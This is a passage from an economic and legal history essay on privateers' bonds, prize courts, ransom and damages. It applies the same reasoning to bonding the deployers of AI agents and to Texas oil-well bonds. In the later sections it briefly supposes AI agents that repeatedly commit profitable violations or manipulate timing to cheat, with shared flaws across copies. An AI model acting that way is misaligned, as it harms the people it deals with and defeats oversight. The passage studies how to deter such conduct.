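| Lawyers' fees | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| Interest | $1,206 | $281 | $281 and a further 6% a year on the added sums |
| **Total** | **$13,247** | **$3,630** | **$4,404 and the further interest** |

The Supreme Court added only $774.21 to the circuit court's award, so the victims recovered less than a third of what they had claimed. Story, who wrote the opinion, did not believe that a British court would have condemned the schooner merely because it had no papers. He therefore considered the ransom unreasonable, especially since the supercargo had relied on a local merchant's opinion instead of consulting a lawyer. The *Scourge*'s owners had to pay the legal charges at Antigua and the cost of raising the cash for them, but not the $1,000 ransom.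 Story also refused to award damages for the loss on the corn, because the schooner had been heading for Antigua anyway and would have met the same falling market, and because the privateer had not caused the damage to the cargo.

The *Scourge*'s men, like those of the *Revenge*, had robbed a neutral ship and let it go, yet the *Scourge*'s owners were liable for the whole proven loss. The two decisions are hard to reconcile. One possible difference is that the *Scourge*'s owners admitted that their men had boarded the schooner believing it was an enemy, and boarding suspected enemy ships was a privateer's ordinary business. The owners also chose not to appeal the circuit court's award, so the Supreme Court did not have to reconsider whether they should pay it. The final sum was in any case smaller than a $5,000 bond.

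### Punitive damages and lost profits

Story called the plunder a "gross and wanton outrage" and said that the Court might have punished the men responsible with extra damages, had they been the defendants. He would not do this to the owners, who had neither ordered the plunder nor approved of it. The law made owners pay for their crew's conduct as a matter of policy, although they could hardly ever recover the money from the crew. He also pointed out that the government had chosen to use privateers, knowing that some would misbehave. Courts would work against that choice if they charged owners discretionary sums "intended to punish offenders".

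Story objected to awarding lost profits because nobody could know what they would have been. Too many things might have gone wrong before the *Amiable Nancy* sold its corn in Bermuda. The Court preferred to award the value of lost property, or the fall in value of damaged property, with interest. Story conceded that this rule might leave some losses uncompensated, but courts could apply it with certainty.

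Governments of the time could estimate a merchant's profit. Under the Jay Treaty, a captor who seized food or other cargo that was contraband only in some circumstances, and seized it for that reason, had to pay its full value with "a reasonable mercantile profit", plus the freight and the cost of the delay. If he failed to pay, his government had to. A merchant whose corn a British captain took under the treaty might therefore have been better compensated than one whose voyage an American crew had ruined by stealing his papers.

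The refusal of punitive damages is easier to defend on grounds of deterrence. An owner who always paid for the full harm his crew did would already have reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. Charging him more might only have persuaded him to give up privateering, since most owners already lost money at it, and the government did not want them to quit. Unpredictable awards would also have made it harder for sureties to judge their risk.

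But the owners of the *Scourge* did not pay for the full harm, and other owners may have paid nothing. The victims won partly because Lathrop, an officer of the privateer, testified against his shipmates. They also needed evidence from Antigua and Port-au-Prince, the supercargo had to travel to the United States, and the case took more than three years. Few sailors who had lost $50 worth of clothes could have managed this alone. If only some victims collect, owners will pay less than the total harm their crews do unless they have to pay extra on the claims that succeed.

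Story's point about innocence does not settle this, because deterrence depends on who could have prevented the plunder. The owners could have picked a stricter captain, or written into the crew's contract that anyone who robbed a neutral would lose his share of the prizes. The crew could rarely pay large damages, so threatening them with punitive damages would have had little effect.

A fixed penalty would have addressed Story's worry about sums left to a judge's discretion. In the 1812 Act, Congress set a $1,000 fine for commanders who failed to keep a proper journal, with half going to the informer, but it set no fixed fine for plundering a neutral ship. The closest equivalent was the bond, and the government that had licensed the privateer decided whether to collect on it.

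## How well the system restrained privateers

Nobody knows what share of privateers' captures were wrongful. No complete list survives of the ships they stopped and the court's ruling on each one, and a historian would also need some way to check whether the rulings were right. The evidence does show that courts sometimes ruled against captors from their own country, that owners planned for this, and that many captures never came before a judge.

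### What the records count

The British Admiralty issued about 25,000 letters of marque between 1689 and 1815. Hillmann and Gathmann (2010) sampled every tenth letter, 2,483 in all, for *Overseas Trade and the Decline of Privateering* and matched them to surviving prize judgments from the High Court of Admiralty. They estimate that British privateers captured about 21 per cent of French merchant ships in wartime. The figure is rough because they scaled it up from the port of Nantes, which handled about a tenth of French overseas trade.

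Their data measure how much harm privateers did to the enemy, but contain much less information about harm to neutrals. Until 1777, the series of judgments they used contained only ordinary condemnations, so it omits ships that the court returned to their owners before then. Later volumes include final judgments in disputed cases, but almost none from the colonial courts, about which neutral merchants complained bitterly. Nobody can therefore calculate a rate of restitution from this series.

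Dividing the number of known abuses by the number of commissions would also be misleading. Leeson and Nowrasteh, in *Was Privateering Plunder Efficient?*, report that 7,100 of the 9,151 British ships that sought commissions between 1739 and 1815 were traders, which carried a commission in case they had a chance to take a prize. Many of them probably never captured anything, and some commissioned ships may not have left port. The rate of abuse per capture must therefore have been higher than the rate per commission.

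The evidence on bonds is even thinner. Leeson and Nowrasteh list several reasons a privateer could forfeit its bond, including seizing neutral ships on purpose and mistreating prisoners, but give no example of one that did. The American government's suit over the *Fly*, which had staged the capture of a smuggler, proves that a government could collect, but one case cannot show how often governments tried. If forfeitures were rare, a count of lawsuits would not reveal whether owners behaved well because they feared losing the money or officials seldom bothered to sue.

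Even a well-documented ruling can be hard to interpret. In 1805 the British privateer *Minerva* captured the *Anna* near the mouth of the Mississippi. The judge, Sir William Scott, learned that the *Minerva*'s men had earlier left the crew of a Spanish prize on an uninhabited island. Leeson and Nowrasteh write that this was why he refused to condemn the *Anna*. If so, the court punished a privateer for an earlier offence by taking away a later prize. But lawyers remember the case for Scott's holding that the capture took place in American waters, where no British ship had the right to make one. Scott did denounce the treatment of the prisoners, but the *Minerva* would probably have lost the *Anna* even if they had been treated well.

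### Reasons to think the checks worked

Tabarrok and Nowrasteh defend privateering as a system that rewarded private owners for serving the public and held them to rules. The first two American captures of 1812 failed in court, which supports their argument. The ships were British, so a court that wanted only to enrich its countrymen could easily have justified condemning both, whether or not their skippers had heard of the war. But these are only two cases, both from the opening weeks of the war, before either side had suffered much.

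Owners' orders to their captains are better evidence of everyday behaviour, because the owners wrote them before anyone had complained. In 1746 twelve owners sent the *Southwell* out of Bristol with 24 guns and 200 men. According to Hillmann and Gathmann, they told the captain to inspect neutral ships trading with French and Spanish ports and to seize them only if he found sufficient evidence. He had to send enough of the captured crew into port for the court to condemn the prize, and to make sure the clerk kept "a just and regular account" of everything done on board. The owners clearly expected to have to prove their case, but their orders don't show whether the captain obeyed them.

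Many of these owners also had plenty to lose. About 80 per cent of Bristol's leading slave, sugar and tobacco traders organised or invested in privateering voyages. A merchant with ships, warehouses and a family in Bristol could not easily disappear when a court ordered him to pay damages. He also depended on foreign trade, so he had some reason to care what foreign merchants thought of him.

Small privateers had the worst reputation. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the British public blamed them for most of the outrages against neutral shipping, and the authorities became more selective about licensing ships of under 100 tons with fewer than ten guns and 40 men. Owners of small ships probably had less wealth for a court to take, which would explain why the threat of damages did less to restrain them. But small ships also tended to hunt close to shore in the English Channel, where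 they would have met many neutrals, so their owners' limited wealth may not fully explain their reputation. In addition to relying on bonds and damages, the government refused some applicants a commission.

Kevin Arlyck's study of cases in American federal courts from 1816 to 1822 offers a more systematic test. Spain's American colonies were fighting for independence, and many of the privateers under their flags had crews and investors from the United States. Spanish and Portuguese consuls sued in these courts to recover captured ships and cargoes, and Arlyck found that they often succeeded. Criminal prosecutions of the privateersmen rarely led to convictions.

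A lawsuit over property had advantages over a prosecution. The ship or cargo was already in port, where a marshal could seize it. A judge decided the case without a jury, whose members might sympathise with the accused. The consul did not have to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. As a permanent official, he could also bring one case after another, while a foreign captain had to go home and earn a living. The acquittal of the men who robbed the *Iris* is consistent with the difficulty of winning a prosecution.

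Arlyck's cases are limited evidence about prize courts. The privateers held foreign commissions, and the American judges were usually deciding whether the privateers had broken American neutrality by arming or recruiting in the United States, so the judges did not have to rule against their own government's war effort. The consuls also could not recover property that the captors had sold in another country. The results show that courts could return illegally captured property within their jurisdiction, even when juries would not punish the people who took it.

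### When governments ordered the seizures

On 6 November 1793 the British government told its captains to seize ships carrying goods from French colonies or supplies to them. Americans did much of this trade. By the following March, the American consul Fulwar Skipwith had counted about 250 American ships seized in the West Indies. British colonial courts had condemned about 150 of them. The navy made many of these captures, but privateers also took part.

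The checks on privateers could do little to prevent seizures that the government's instructions allowed. A captain who followed his instructions had not broken the terms of his bond. He also had a good defence against damages, because the instructions gave him grounds for the seizure. The checks held captors to their government's policy, so they protected neutral merchants only while that government wanted to protect them.

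British prize courts were tied to the same policy. Their decisions were appealed to a panel on which most of the judges present had to be members of the king's Privy Council. The king in council also issued the orders on what captors could seize, so in effect these men judged cases under rules they had helped to make. Judge Richard Peters, who had kept the records of Pennsylvania's colonial admiralty court before independence, described this connection in his notes to the Pennsylvania district court's *Jennings v. Carson*. He complained that British prize courts followed "the ebbs and flows of executive policy" when they should have followed international law.

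Peters was hardly neutral, since he was an American writing when Britain was again seizing American ships. But he admired the rest of the British judiciary, including the branch of the admiralty court that heard private disputes, and he acknowledged that Parliament had put the colonial prize courts on a "more independent and just" footing in 1801. Until then, colonial judges had lived largely on fees from the cases before them. This gave them a reason to please captors, because a privateer's captain could take his next prize to a different port and the judge would lose the fee.

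American merchants eventually got their money through diplomacy. The Jay Treaty of 1794 set up a commission to compensate owners who could not get adequate payment through the ordinary courts. Each government chose two commissioners, and those four drew lots for a fifth, who turned out to be an American, John Trumbull. Britain paid American claimants more than $10 million, about 750 times the larger of the two bonds the treaty set for privateer commanders.

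The sum is the best available measure of how much the British courts had failed to put right. It is an imperfect measure because Americans held three of the commission's five seats and many of the losses came from naval captures. Still, the British government accepted the awards. It paid them from its treasury, so the captors and colonial judges who had done the damage had little to fear from the commission. Merchants also had to wait, because the commission stopped work in 1799 after a dispute over a separate commission on debts and did not finish until 1804.

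Merchants who lost ships to France did much worse. French captors took roughly 300 American ships in a year from the middle of 1796, and French courts condemned many of them because they lacked a crew list in the form that France required. In a convention of 1800, the United States dropped its citizens' claims, and France released it from their old alliance. The merchants argued that their own government had traded away their claims for this release and should therefore pay them. Congress did not let the Court of Claims examine these "French spoliation claims" until 1885, when the owners were dead. Congress later paid the heirs only some of the awards.

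### Winning a case and not being paid

A fair ruling did little good if nobody carried it out. In July 1778 the American privateer *Addition* captured the sloop *George*, which belonged to Richard Jennings, a Dutch subject. The captors said it was carrying British goods, and a state court in New Jersey condemned it after a jury trial. Jennings appealed to the court Congress had set up for prize cases. In December 1780 that court reversed the judgment and ordered New Jersey's court to return his property and pay his costs, though not damages.

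The sloop and its cargo could no longer be returned because an official had sold them. He was holding the proceeds in paper money that had lost much of its value. Jennings sued Joseph Carson, one of the privateer's owners, in the federal court in Pennsylvania. Carson died, and the case continued against his executors. In 1792 Peters ruled that his court had the power to hear prize cases, but he later dismissed the suit because he did not think he could enforce an order of the old appeals court.

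The US Supreme Court overruled him on this point in 1799. Jennings then won in Peters's court, but lost in the circuit court in 1804 and in the Supreme Court in 1807. Chief Justice Marshall held that the *George* had been in the custody of the New Jersey court, which had the power to sell it and hold the proceeds during the appeal. Carson's estate therefore did not have to pay Jennings money that the captors had never received. Jennings's suit ended with him recovering nothing, 29 years after the capture and 27 years after a court had declared it wrongful.

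The custody rule had the sensible purpose of stopping captors from spending the proceeds before the case was over. In Jennings's case it also moved the risk of inflation and official neglect from the captors to the victim. If the New Jersey court had kept the proceeds in silver, or made the captors guarantee their value, he would have been much better off.

Jennings's case was extreme but not unique. Peters wrote that states and individuals had too often resisted the old appeals court's orders, and that some orders had still not been carried out. The long dispute over the *Lusanna* also arose from such resistance. This happened mainly because the national government was weak before 1789, when Congress could hear an appeal but could not make a state obey. Federal courts had firmer powers by the War of 1812, so these cases are poor evidence of how promptly those courts enforced their judgments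 during that war.

### Captures that never reached a court

Many ships that privateers captured never came before a prize court. In the War of 1812, fewer than a third of the American crews sent to sail prizes into port arrived, according to figures that Leeson and Nowrasteh take from the historian Jerome Garitee. The British recaptured many of the rest. Privateers also burned or sank prizes they could not spare men to sail, and released others after looting them. The crew of the American privateer *Yankee* found that the British schooner *Ceres* was carrying only farm produce, so they took what was worth having and released the ship.

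Captors could also demand a ransom. According to Leeson and Nowrasteh, the captor and the captured master agreed on a price and signed two copies of a contract called a ransom bill. The master promised that his ship's owner would pay, and the captor promised that other privateers from his country and its allies would leave the ship alone on its way to a named port. If one of them stopped the ship, the master showed him the bill.

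In October 1711 the privateer *Ambuscade* of Bristol captured the French ship *Saint Nicolas*, which carried salt, oil and 9,000 fish. Its master, Jacques Ayreau, agreed to pay a ransom of about £950 and had seventy days to finish his voyage. Two men from his ship went with the captors as hostages until the money arrived, and the French side had to pay three shillings and fourpence a day for their food.

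The hostages were the captor's main security. When the owners of the English ship *Reyner* failed to pay a ransom of £170 in the 1690s, its master, John Munden, sued from a prison in St Malo. The law let him proceed against the ship itself, and he won the money and his freedom. A captor could also wait until a defaulter's ship entered a foreign port and have it seized there for the debt.

Both sides often gained from such a deal. Captain Nathaniel Fanning ransomed two British ships for 3,200 guineas, about half what they were worth, because he did not want to risk sending them to France. The merchants kept the other half, and nobody had to fight. Ransom was therefore common, although its frequency varied greatly between ports and wars:

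| War | Captors | Share of captures ransomed |
|---|---|---:|
| Grand Alliance (1688–97) | Privateers from St Malo | over 30% |
| Spanish Succession (1701–14) | Privateers from St Malo | nearly 24% |
| Spanish Succession | Privateers from Dunkirk and Calais | nearly 56% |
| Spanish Succession | All French privateers | almost 30% |
| American Revolution (1776–83) | Foreign privateers attacking British ships | about 15% |

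In the last of these wars, privateers captured 3,386 British merchant ships and ransomed 507 of them. The Royal Navy recaptured another 495. The ransomed and recaptured ships made up about 30 per cent of the captures, and few of them can have come before a court in the captor's country. These figures cover only enemy ships, and the number of neutrals that paid ransoms is unknown.

Ransom was most harmful to neutrals because it let a captor collect money for a ship that a court would have made him give back. Suppose a neutral merchant was sure to win in court, but expected the delay to cost him $3,000, which he could not recover because the captor had probable cause. He would save money by paying any ransom below $3,000, and the captor would profit from an innocent ship without a judge looking at its papers. A modern company can similarly keep its mistakes off the record by quietly settling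 complaints.

A ransom bill could even contain evidence in the captor's favour. Ayreau signed a statement that the *Ambuscade*'s men had not mistreated his crew or stolen from his ship since the agreement. The statement may well have been true, but he signed it while the privateer still had him in its power and was about to sail away with two of his men, so a court should not have given it much weight.

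Hillmann and Gathmann explain that ransoms made it easier for captors to conceal and embezzle prizes, and that neutrals tended to pay when they could have fought for their property in court. Parliament therefore limited the practice, and in 1759 it made ransoming a neutral ship a capital offence. It later banned ransoms altogether, for British merchants in 1782 and for British privateers in 1793, according to Leeson and Nowrasteh. British merchants still gave ransom bills to American privateers in the War of 1812, because anyone who wanted to trade in foreign ports had to honour his debts there.

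Leeson and Nowrasteh argue that ransom reduced the waste of war, because it saved ships, cargoes and lives that might have been lost in a fight or on a dangerous voyage to port. They concede that it also made privateering more profitable and so may have encouraged more attacks. Their argument is persuasive for enemy ships, which the captor could lawfully have taken. For neutral ships, it leaves out the loss of a court's judgment on whether the capture was lawful.

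### Why privateering ended

If governments abolished privateering because nobody could control it, that would count heavily against bonds and prize courts. Peter Neal, a lawyer and army reservist, gives roughly this explanation in *Pirates, Privateers, and Cartels* (Neal, 2025), arguing that privateers were hard to regulate and often ignored international law, and that governments came to believe only public forces should fight wars. People said similar things at the time. In 1823 John Quincy Adams, then secretary of state, wrote that any nation that gave up the slave trade should also give up raiding merchant ships.

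Hillmann and Gathmann give an economic explanation for the decline of British privateering. A merchant in wartime could send his ship to trade or to raid enemy shipping, and trade became the better choice. The chance that a privateering voyage would take a prize fell from 50 per cent in the American Revolutionary War to 10 per cent in the Napoleonic Wars. Meanwhile Britain's overseas trade grew, and after 1784 a stronger Royal Navy made trade routes safer. They calculate that better opportunities in trade and lower gains from raiding account for more than 60 per cent of the decline.

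Many historians give more weight to the state in explaining the decline of privateering. As governments became better at raising taxes, they could afford professional navies and no longer needed private ones. Hillmann and Gathmann think this overlooks whether merchants wanted to go privateering, but the two explanations overlap, since the navy's growth also made ordinary trade safer. Hillmann and Gathmann rule out the ban on ransoms as the cause because Britain issued more commissions in the American Revolutionary War than in any other war they studied, when by their account ransoming was already illegal. This evidence is weaker if Leeson and Nowrasteh are right that British privateers could take ransoms until 1793.

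These explanations concern different events. British merchants had largely lost interest in privateering by 1815, but governments did not abolish it until the Declaration of Paris in 1856, at the end of the Crimean War. Britain and France had not issued any letters of marque in that war, so they lost little by abolishing the practice. Britain, with the strongest navy and a huge merchant fleet, stood to gain if its future enemies also stopped using privateers.

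The United States refused to sign the 1856 Declaration of Paris, which abolished privateering, because President Franklin Pierce feared that abolition would favour European powers with large navies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Letters of Marque and Reprisal (Part 2)* (2025). Congress authorised letters of marque again during the Civil War, but President Lincoln never issued any, partly because the navy was better suited to blockading the South. Around the start of the twentieth century, Congress abolished prize money, which removed the financial reason for privateering.

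Abuse was therefore one of several reasons privateering ended, and probably not the one that persuaded British shipowners to stop. The end of privateering does not show whether bonds and courts had worked, because a government that no longer needed privateers had no reason to tolerate even modest trouble from them.

### Attempts to bring it back

American legislators have recently tried to revive letters of marque. In February 2025, Representative Tim Burchett introduced the House's *Cartel Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, which would let the president license private groups to act against drug cartels. Senator Mike Lee introduced a Senate version with the same title in December. The House's *Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act of 2025*, introduced between the two, is aimed at people and foreign governments involved in cybercrime.

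Lee's cartel bill and the Scam Farms bill have the same bond clause. The president could not issue a letter of marque without a security bond, in an amount he thought sufficient to make the holder obey the letter's terms. Unlike the 1812 Act, the bills do not set a sum, require independent sureties or make holders promise to pay for damage.

The two bills also don't name a court to review seizures afterwards or say who would own the seized property. They would let a licence holder seize the person and property of anyone outside the United States whom the president had determined to be a member of a cartel or criminal enterprise and responsible for aggression against the country. Older law still gives federal district courts power over prizes, but it is unclear whether a bank account or a house in Mexico would count as one. Privateer owners went to court because they needed good title to what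 they captured, and the bills don't give licence holders that reason to go. The title of the Bull Moose Project's *Modernizing Prize Courts for Letters of Marque in the United States* suggests that some supporters of letters of marque want to update prize courts too.

Lee has said letters of marque could be an "effective alternative to war" and accused critics of putting vague ideas of international law ahead of American interests. Neal replies that Mexico would probably treat an armed raid as an act of war, and that people paid by the seizure would have a strong incentive to choose the wrong targets. Choosing the wrong target is a bigger problem online, where attackers disguise themselves and a private hacker could easily hit an innocent company's computers. Neal would rather pay for information and leave arrests to the government, as the State Department does with rewards of up to $25 million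 for help in catching drug traffickers.

Neal's worry about incentives is sound, but his main historical example is doubtful. He writes that after the War of 1812 Congress licensed privateers against Caribbean pirates, and that many of these privateers began to attack neutral and American ships. The Congressional Research Service does not mention these licences in its account of American practice, and Neal says elsewhere in the article that the United States last used letters of marque in the War of 1812.

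In July 2026 Lee introduced another bill, the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act, which would let licensed hackers share their profits with the government. It had made no progress when the White House issued a memorandum on cybercrime in August. Hardy (2026) points out in *Missed the Marque* that although the press called the participants "cyber privateers", the memorandum treats them as contractors. Companies would go through security vetting and would need advance approval for their operations from two officials, one chosen by the attorney general and one by the secretary of homeland security.

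Supporters say that such companies could pursue criminals whom the government has no time for. Hardy cites the analyst Tom Uren, who argues that the FBI can go after only the most important groups and that military hackers have other priorities. Hardy accepts that the gap exists but doubts that the best firms will sign up, because the memorandum offers them no obvious way to make money. They would also face a legal risk, because no court has decided whether the police exception in the main American hacking law covers a private company working for the government.

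The memorandum does let the government require a company to keep at least $1 million in a bond or in escrow, where a third party holds the money. The company would forfeit the money if it failed to comply with its agreement, but Hardy notes that the memorandum does not define non-compliance. So a company could not tell beforehand whether it would lose the money for breaking into the wrong computer, and neither could the computer's owner.

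## How large a bond must be to deter

In 1812 Congress based a privateer's bond on the size of its crew, which had little to do with how much the owners could gain from a wrongful capture or how likely they were to pay for one. Economists start from those two quantities. Suppose a wrongful action brings in a gain g, and there is a probability p that whoever profits from it later has to pay a sum S. On average, the action costs them p × S. It stops being profitable when that cost is at least as large as the gain, so the sum at risk must satisfy

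S ≥ g / p

If an owner could make $2,500 from an unlawful capture and thought he had an even chance of getting away with it, he would need to have $5,000 at stake to be deterred, the amount of the smaller 1812 bond. If he thought his chance was nine in ten, he would need to have $25,000 at stake.

If a wrongdoer who loses in court must also give back the gain, he keeps g only with probability 1 − p, and the required sum falls from g/p to g(1 − p)/p. *ECO/CPO-DAG* (2026), a proposal for making companies in a supply chain stake money on the truth of their reports, derives both sums and treats the larger as the safer target. Prize courts took wrongful prizes away from captors, so the owner with an even chance of punishment needed only $2,500 at stake on top of the prize. A company that charges a subscription for its AI agent usually keeps the revenue. But the difference hardly matters when wrongdoers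 are rarely caught. For a gain of $2 and a 1 per cent chance of punishment, the two sums are $200 and $198.

The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance of detection, because it depends on the kind of wrongdoing and on who is checking. *AgentCity* (2026), a design in which AI agents stake money on their work, estimates that its weakest check would almost never detect an agent manipulating timing, while stronger checks would have detection rates of 67 per cent and at least 90 per cent. To deter cheating, an agent's owner would have to stake about 1.5 times the potential gain at the 67 per cent rate and about 1.1 times at the 90 per cent rate. Under the weakest check, no stake the owner could afford would be large enough.

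### Who needs a bond

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, considered officials who might take bribes. Suppose an inspector is offered $10,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of losing his job if he accepts. He will take the money unless the job is worth at least $50,000 more to him than his next best choice. His employer could pay him that much extra, but then people would compete for an overpaid job. Becker and Stigler instead proposed charging him an entrance fee as a bond, paying him the interest on it as part of his salary, and returning it as a pension if he retired with a clean record. The bond costs an honest inspector nothing over his career, and it still deters him in his last year, when he has little future salary to lose.

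They also suggested letting private enforcers keep the fines paid by offenders they convicted, and making them pay the legal expenses of people they accused unsuccessfully. Prize courts rewarded and penalised captors in much the same way.

An inspector without savings cannot pay the entrance fee, and a company without savings cannot post a bond. Yet bonds are useful precisely because some companies lack the money to pay for the harm they might cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person can lose only $30,000, so he acts as if his liability were $30,000. Economists call such people judgment-proof. They take too little care and engage in risky activities that they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

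Suppose a deployer can spend $2,000 on a safeguard that cuts the chance of a $100,000 loss to strangers from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents $4,000 of harm on average. A deployer with $100,000 at stake would buy it, but one with $30,000 at stake would not, because the safeguard would reduce its expected payments by only $1,200. A deployer would need more than $50,000 at stake for the safeguard to save it more than $2,000.

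That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the deployer pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, the deployer pays only if it was careless, so buying the safeguard would free it from liability and lower the threshold to $40,000. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under negligence, though it does not go away.

A bond helps if it brings in money that a victim could not otherwise reach. A deployer with $30,000 cannot post a $50,000 bond from its own funds, but its owners can pledge their personal savings or pay a surety to guarantee the sum. The surety could recover no more than $30,000 from the company, so it has a reason to check the company's safeguards before it signs. A bond also stops a company from paying its cash out to shareholders before a claim arrives.

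A $50,000 bond changes almost nothing for a company with billions in assets that courts can seize, because the company would have to pay any judgment anyway. But the company may still have too little reason to behave well if judgments are small. If victims prove only one violation in a hundred, and courts award each of those victims the $2 he lost, even a very rich company makes money by cheating. A larger bond would not help, because it makes a debt easier to collect without increasing what the company owes. To remove that profit, the law would have to set a penalty of $200 for each proven violation.

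### When violations outrun the first ruling

The basic condition treats each violation as if it had its own bond. This was a reasonable approximation for privateers, who could make only a few captures before a court judged the first one. But a company that deploys an AI agent usually has one bond for everything the agent does, and the agent can do a great deal before anyone rules on its first mistake.

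Suppose an agent wrongly gains $2 for its deployer with each violation, and a victim has a 1 per cent chance of proving it. Each proven violation must then cost the deployer $200. At 1,000 violations a day, the agent gains $100,000 from 50,000 violations in fifty days, about as long as the case of the *Lusanna* took to come to trial. Victims will eventually prove about 500 of those violations, so the deployer must be able to pay $100,000.

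A $10,000 bond covers only 50 of those claims. If claimants can't reach the deployer's other money, the bond deters it only up to 5,000 violations, where its gain and expected loss are both $10,000. Further violations cost it nothing, so a deployer that commits 50,000 loses the whole bond and is still $90,000 ahead.

In general, n violations bring in n × g. Victims prove about n × p of them, and each proven violation costs the deployer g/p, so the total payable is also n × g. The bond must therefore be at least as large as everything the agent could wrongly gain before the deployer has to pay or stop. In practice it should be somewhat larger, because the number of proven claims varies by chance. After 5,000 violations, victims might prove 43 or 57 instead of 50. The bond can pay at most 50 claims, so years with more proven claims don't offset years with fewer, and the deployer pays about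 $9,400 on average, slightly less than it gains.

A government can keep the sum manageable by making the company refill its bond. American freight brokers, who find trucking companies to carry customers' goods, already work under such a rule. Some brokers keep the customer's money without paying the trucker. Each broker must have a $75,000 bond or trust fund. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Property broker surety bond or trust fund* (2026), a surety that pays a claim from the bond must tell the regulator within two business days. The regulator then warns the broker, who has seven business days to restore the bond or lose the right to operate.

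This works on brokers who want to stay in business, because it puts their future profits at risk as well as the bond. A broker who plans to disappear has no reason to refill the bond. The rule is also slow compared with how fast an agent can act. If a broker ignores a claim, the surety waits seven business days before paying, so at least sixteen business days can pass between the claim and the suspension. An agent committing 1,000 violations a day would add about 22,000 in that time, worth $44,000 to its deployer.

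Waiting for final rulings would be worse, since in the fifty-day example all 50,000 violations happen before the first ruling. The broker rule partly avoids this, because a surety can report a broker as soon as it has valid claims that would take the bond below $75,000. A similar rule for AI agents would need a quick way to reject bad claims, or a competitor could shut down an honest company by filing many of them.

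Refilling the bond also fails when one flaw causes many violations, which can happen because copies of an agent share its faults. Suppose the flaw behind the 50,000 violations has a 1 per cent chance of being discovered, and that discovery would prove all of them at once. The deployer still gains $100,000 but has a 99 per cent chance of paying nothing. Deterring it would require a $10 million loss on discovery, a hundred times the amount needed when victims proved their claims independently.

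Shared flaws are dangerous for sureties too. A surety that guarantees $10,000 for each of 1,000 deployers, and expects 1 per cent of them to default in a year, plans to pay about $100,000. If all the deployers use the same faulty model, it could owe $10 million in a week. Sureties would have to limit how many customers they accept who use the same model, or hold far more money than their usual losses would require.

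### What happened when Texas required bonds

The best evidence on bonds comes from the Texas oil and gas industry. The owner of a worn-out well must plug it, because an unplugged well can leak gas and pollute groundwater. When owners went bankrupt before plugging their wells, the job fell to the state. Texas asked drillers for financial security in the 1990s, but its terms were generous. Drillers who could show an acceptable environmental record had alternatives to a bond, including a $100 annual fee, according to the legislature's House Research Organization.

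In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every driller to have a bond, starting when it renewed its annual licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The Texas Natural Resources Code's *Blanket Bond* (2019) sets the amount at $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for 11 to 99, and $250,000 for 100 or more.

The state had assigned the renewal months, so drillers could not choose when the rule reached them. The economist Judson Boomhower, in *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*, could therefore compare the output of drillers who already had bonds with that of drillers who did not yet need them. The smallest fifth of drillers each had revenue of less than about $27,000 a year, so even the lowest bond was roughly equal to a year's revenue. The largest fifth each took in more than $1 million. He also estimated how many drillers left the industry each year, among those producing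 before 1997:

| Size of driller | Year before bonds | Year bonds came in | Year after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| **All drillers** | **9.2%** | **14.9%** | **5.5%** |

In most of Boomhower's estimates, the rule's own effect was about five to seven percentage points across the industry. Small drillers who stayed cut output by about 5 per cent. Those who left cleaned up more of their wells, abandoning about three a month after the change, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a quarter overall. The improvement came from small drillers, while large ones carried on much as before, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). Shavell's theory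 predicts this, because the large drillers already had plenty to lose.

Blowouts, in which oil or gas bursts out of a well, fell by 69 per cent, but this figure is less certain than Boomhower's result for abandoned wells. Half the blowout records did not identify the drilling permit, so he used statewide totals. The fall also shrinks to 51 per cent when he compares Texas with neighbouring Louisiana, while the result for abandoned wells barely changes.

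The bonds worked even though they were much smaller than the harm from an abandoned well, which Boomhower very roughly estimates at $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. To deter, a bond has to outweigh the wrongdoer's gain, which here is the money saved by not plugging the well. Plugging a Texas well cost about $5,600 on average in the early 2000s, and an abandoned well can't be moved, so its owner was very likely to lose the bond. A $25,000 bond was more than a driller could save by abandoning four wells. It was not enough to deter a driller with ten, so the bond alone may not explain the whole improvement. The companies that guaranteed the bonds probably helped by charging more to drillers with poor safety records, and the worst of those drillers left the market.

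Another reason large drillers are safer to guarantee, in Boomhower's model, is that accidents at different wells are mostly independent, so a company with many wells can pay for an accident at one out of the profits from the others. A large company running thousands of copies of one AI agent may lack this protection, because the copies can all fail in the same way.

### Bonds that were too small

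A bond fixed in dollars deters less as the gain from breaking the rules grows. Plugging an abandoned well cost Texas an average of $23,807 in 2016 and $55,629 in 2026, according to *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026). At the 2026 cost, a driller who abandoned ten wells would save more than $550,000 and lose a $25,000 bond. The state's list of abandoned wells grew from 5,728 in September 2011 to 10,029 in August 2025, although the state had plugged more than 16,000 by then, according to the Railroad Commission of Texas' *2025 Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025). The commission attributes much of the increase to volatility in the energy industry. Adequate bonds would have paid to plug the wells left behind by drillers that falling prices bankrupted.

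Texas's bonds also share the weakness of any single bond that covers many violations. A driller with 20 wells can buy 70 more and still need only a $50,000 bond, or about $560 a well. A state review proposed smaller steps between bond amounts, which would have raised the share of plugging costs that bonds cover from 15.9 to 21.5 per cent, according to *RRC Sunset Review Part III* by the law firm Graves Dougherty Hearon & Moody. The trade association TIPRO (2023) replies that bonds were meant to pay only part of the bill, with industry fees and taxes covering most of the rest. Those fees get wells plugged, but they give a driller little reason to plug its own, because it pays much the same whether or not it abandons them.

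Owners can also sell their obligations. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman find in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that low-earning American wells are especially likely to pass to low-earning companies. Wells that have changed hands produce about as much as similar wells but are less likely to be plugged. A rich AI company could do much the same by moving its riskiest agents into a subsidiary with hardly any assets. A bond would matter a great deal there, even though the parent company could pay any judgment.

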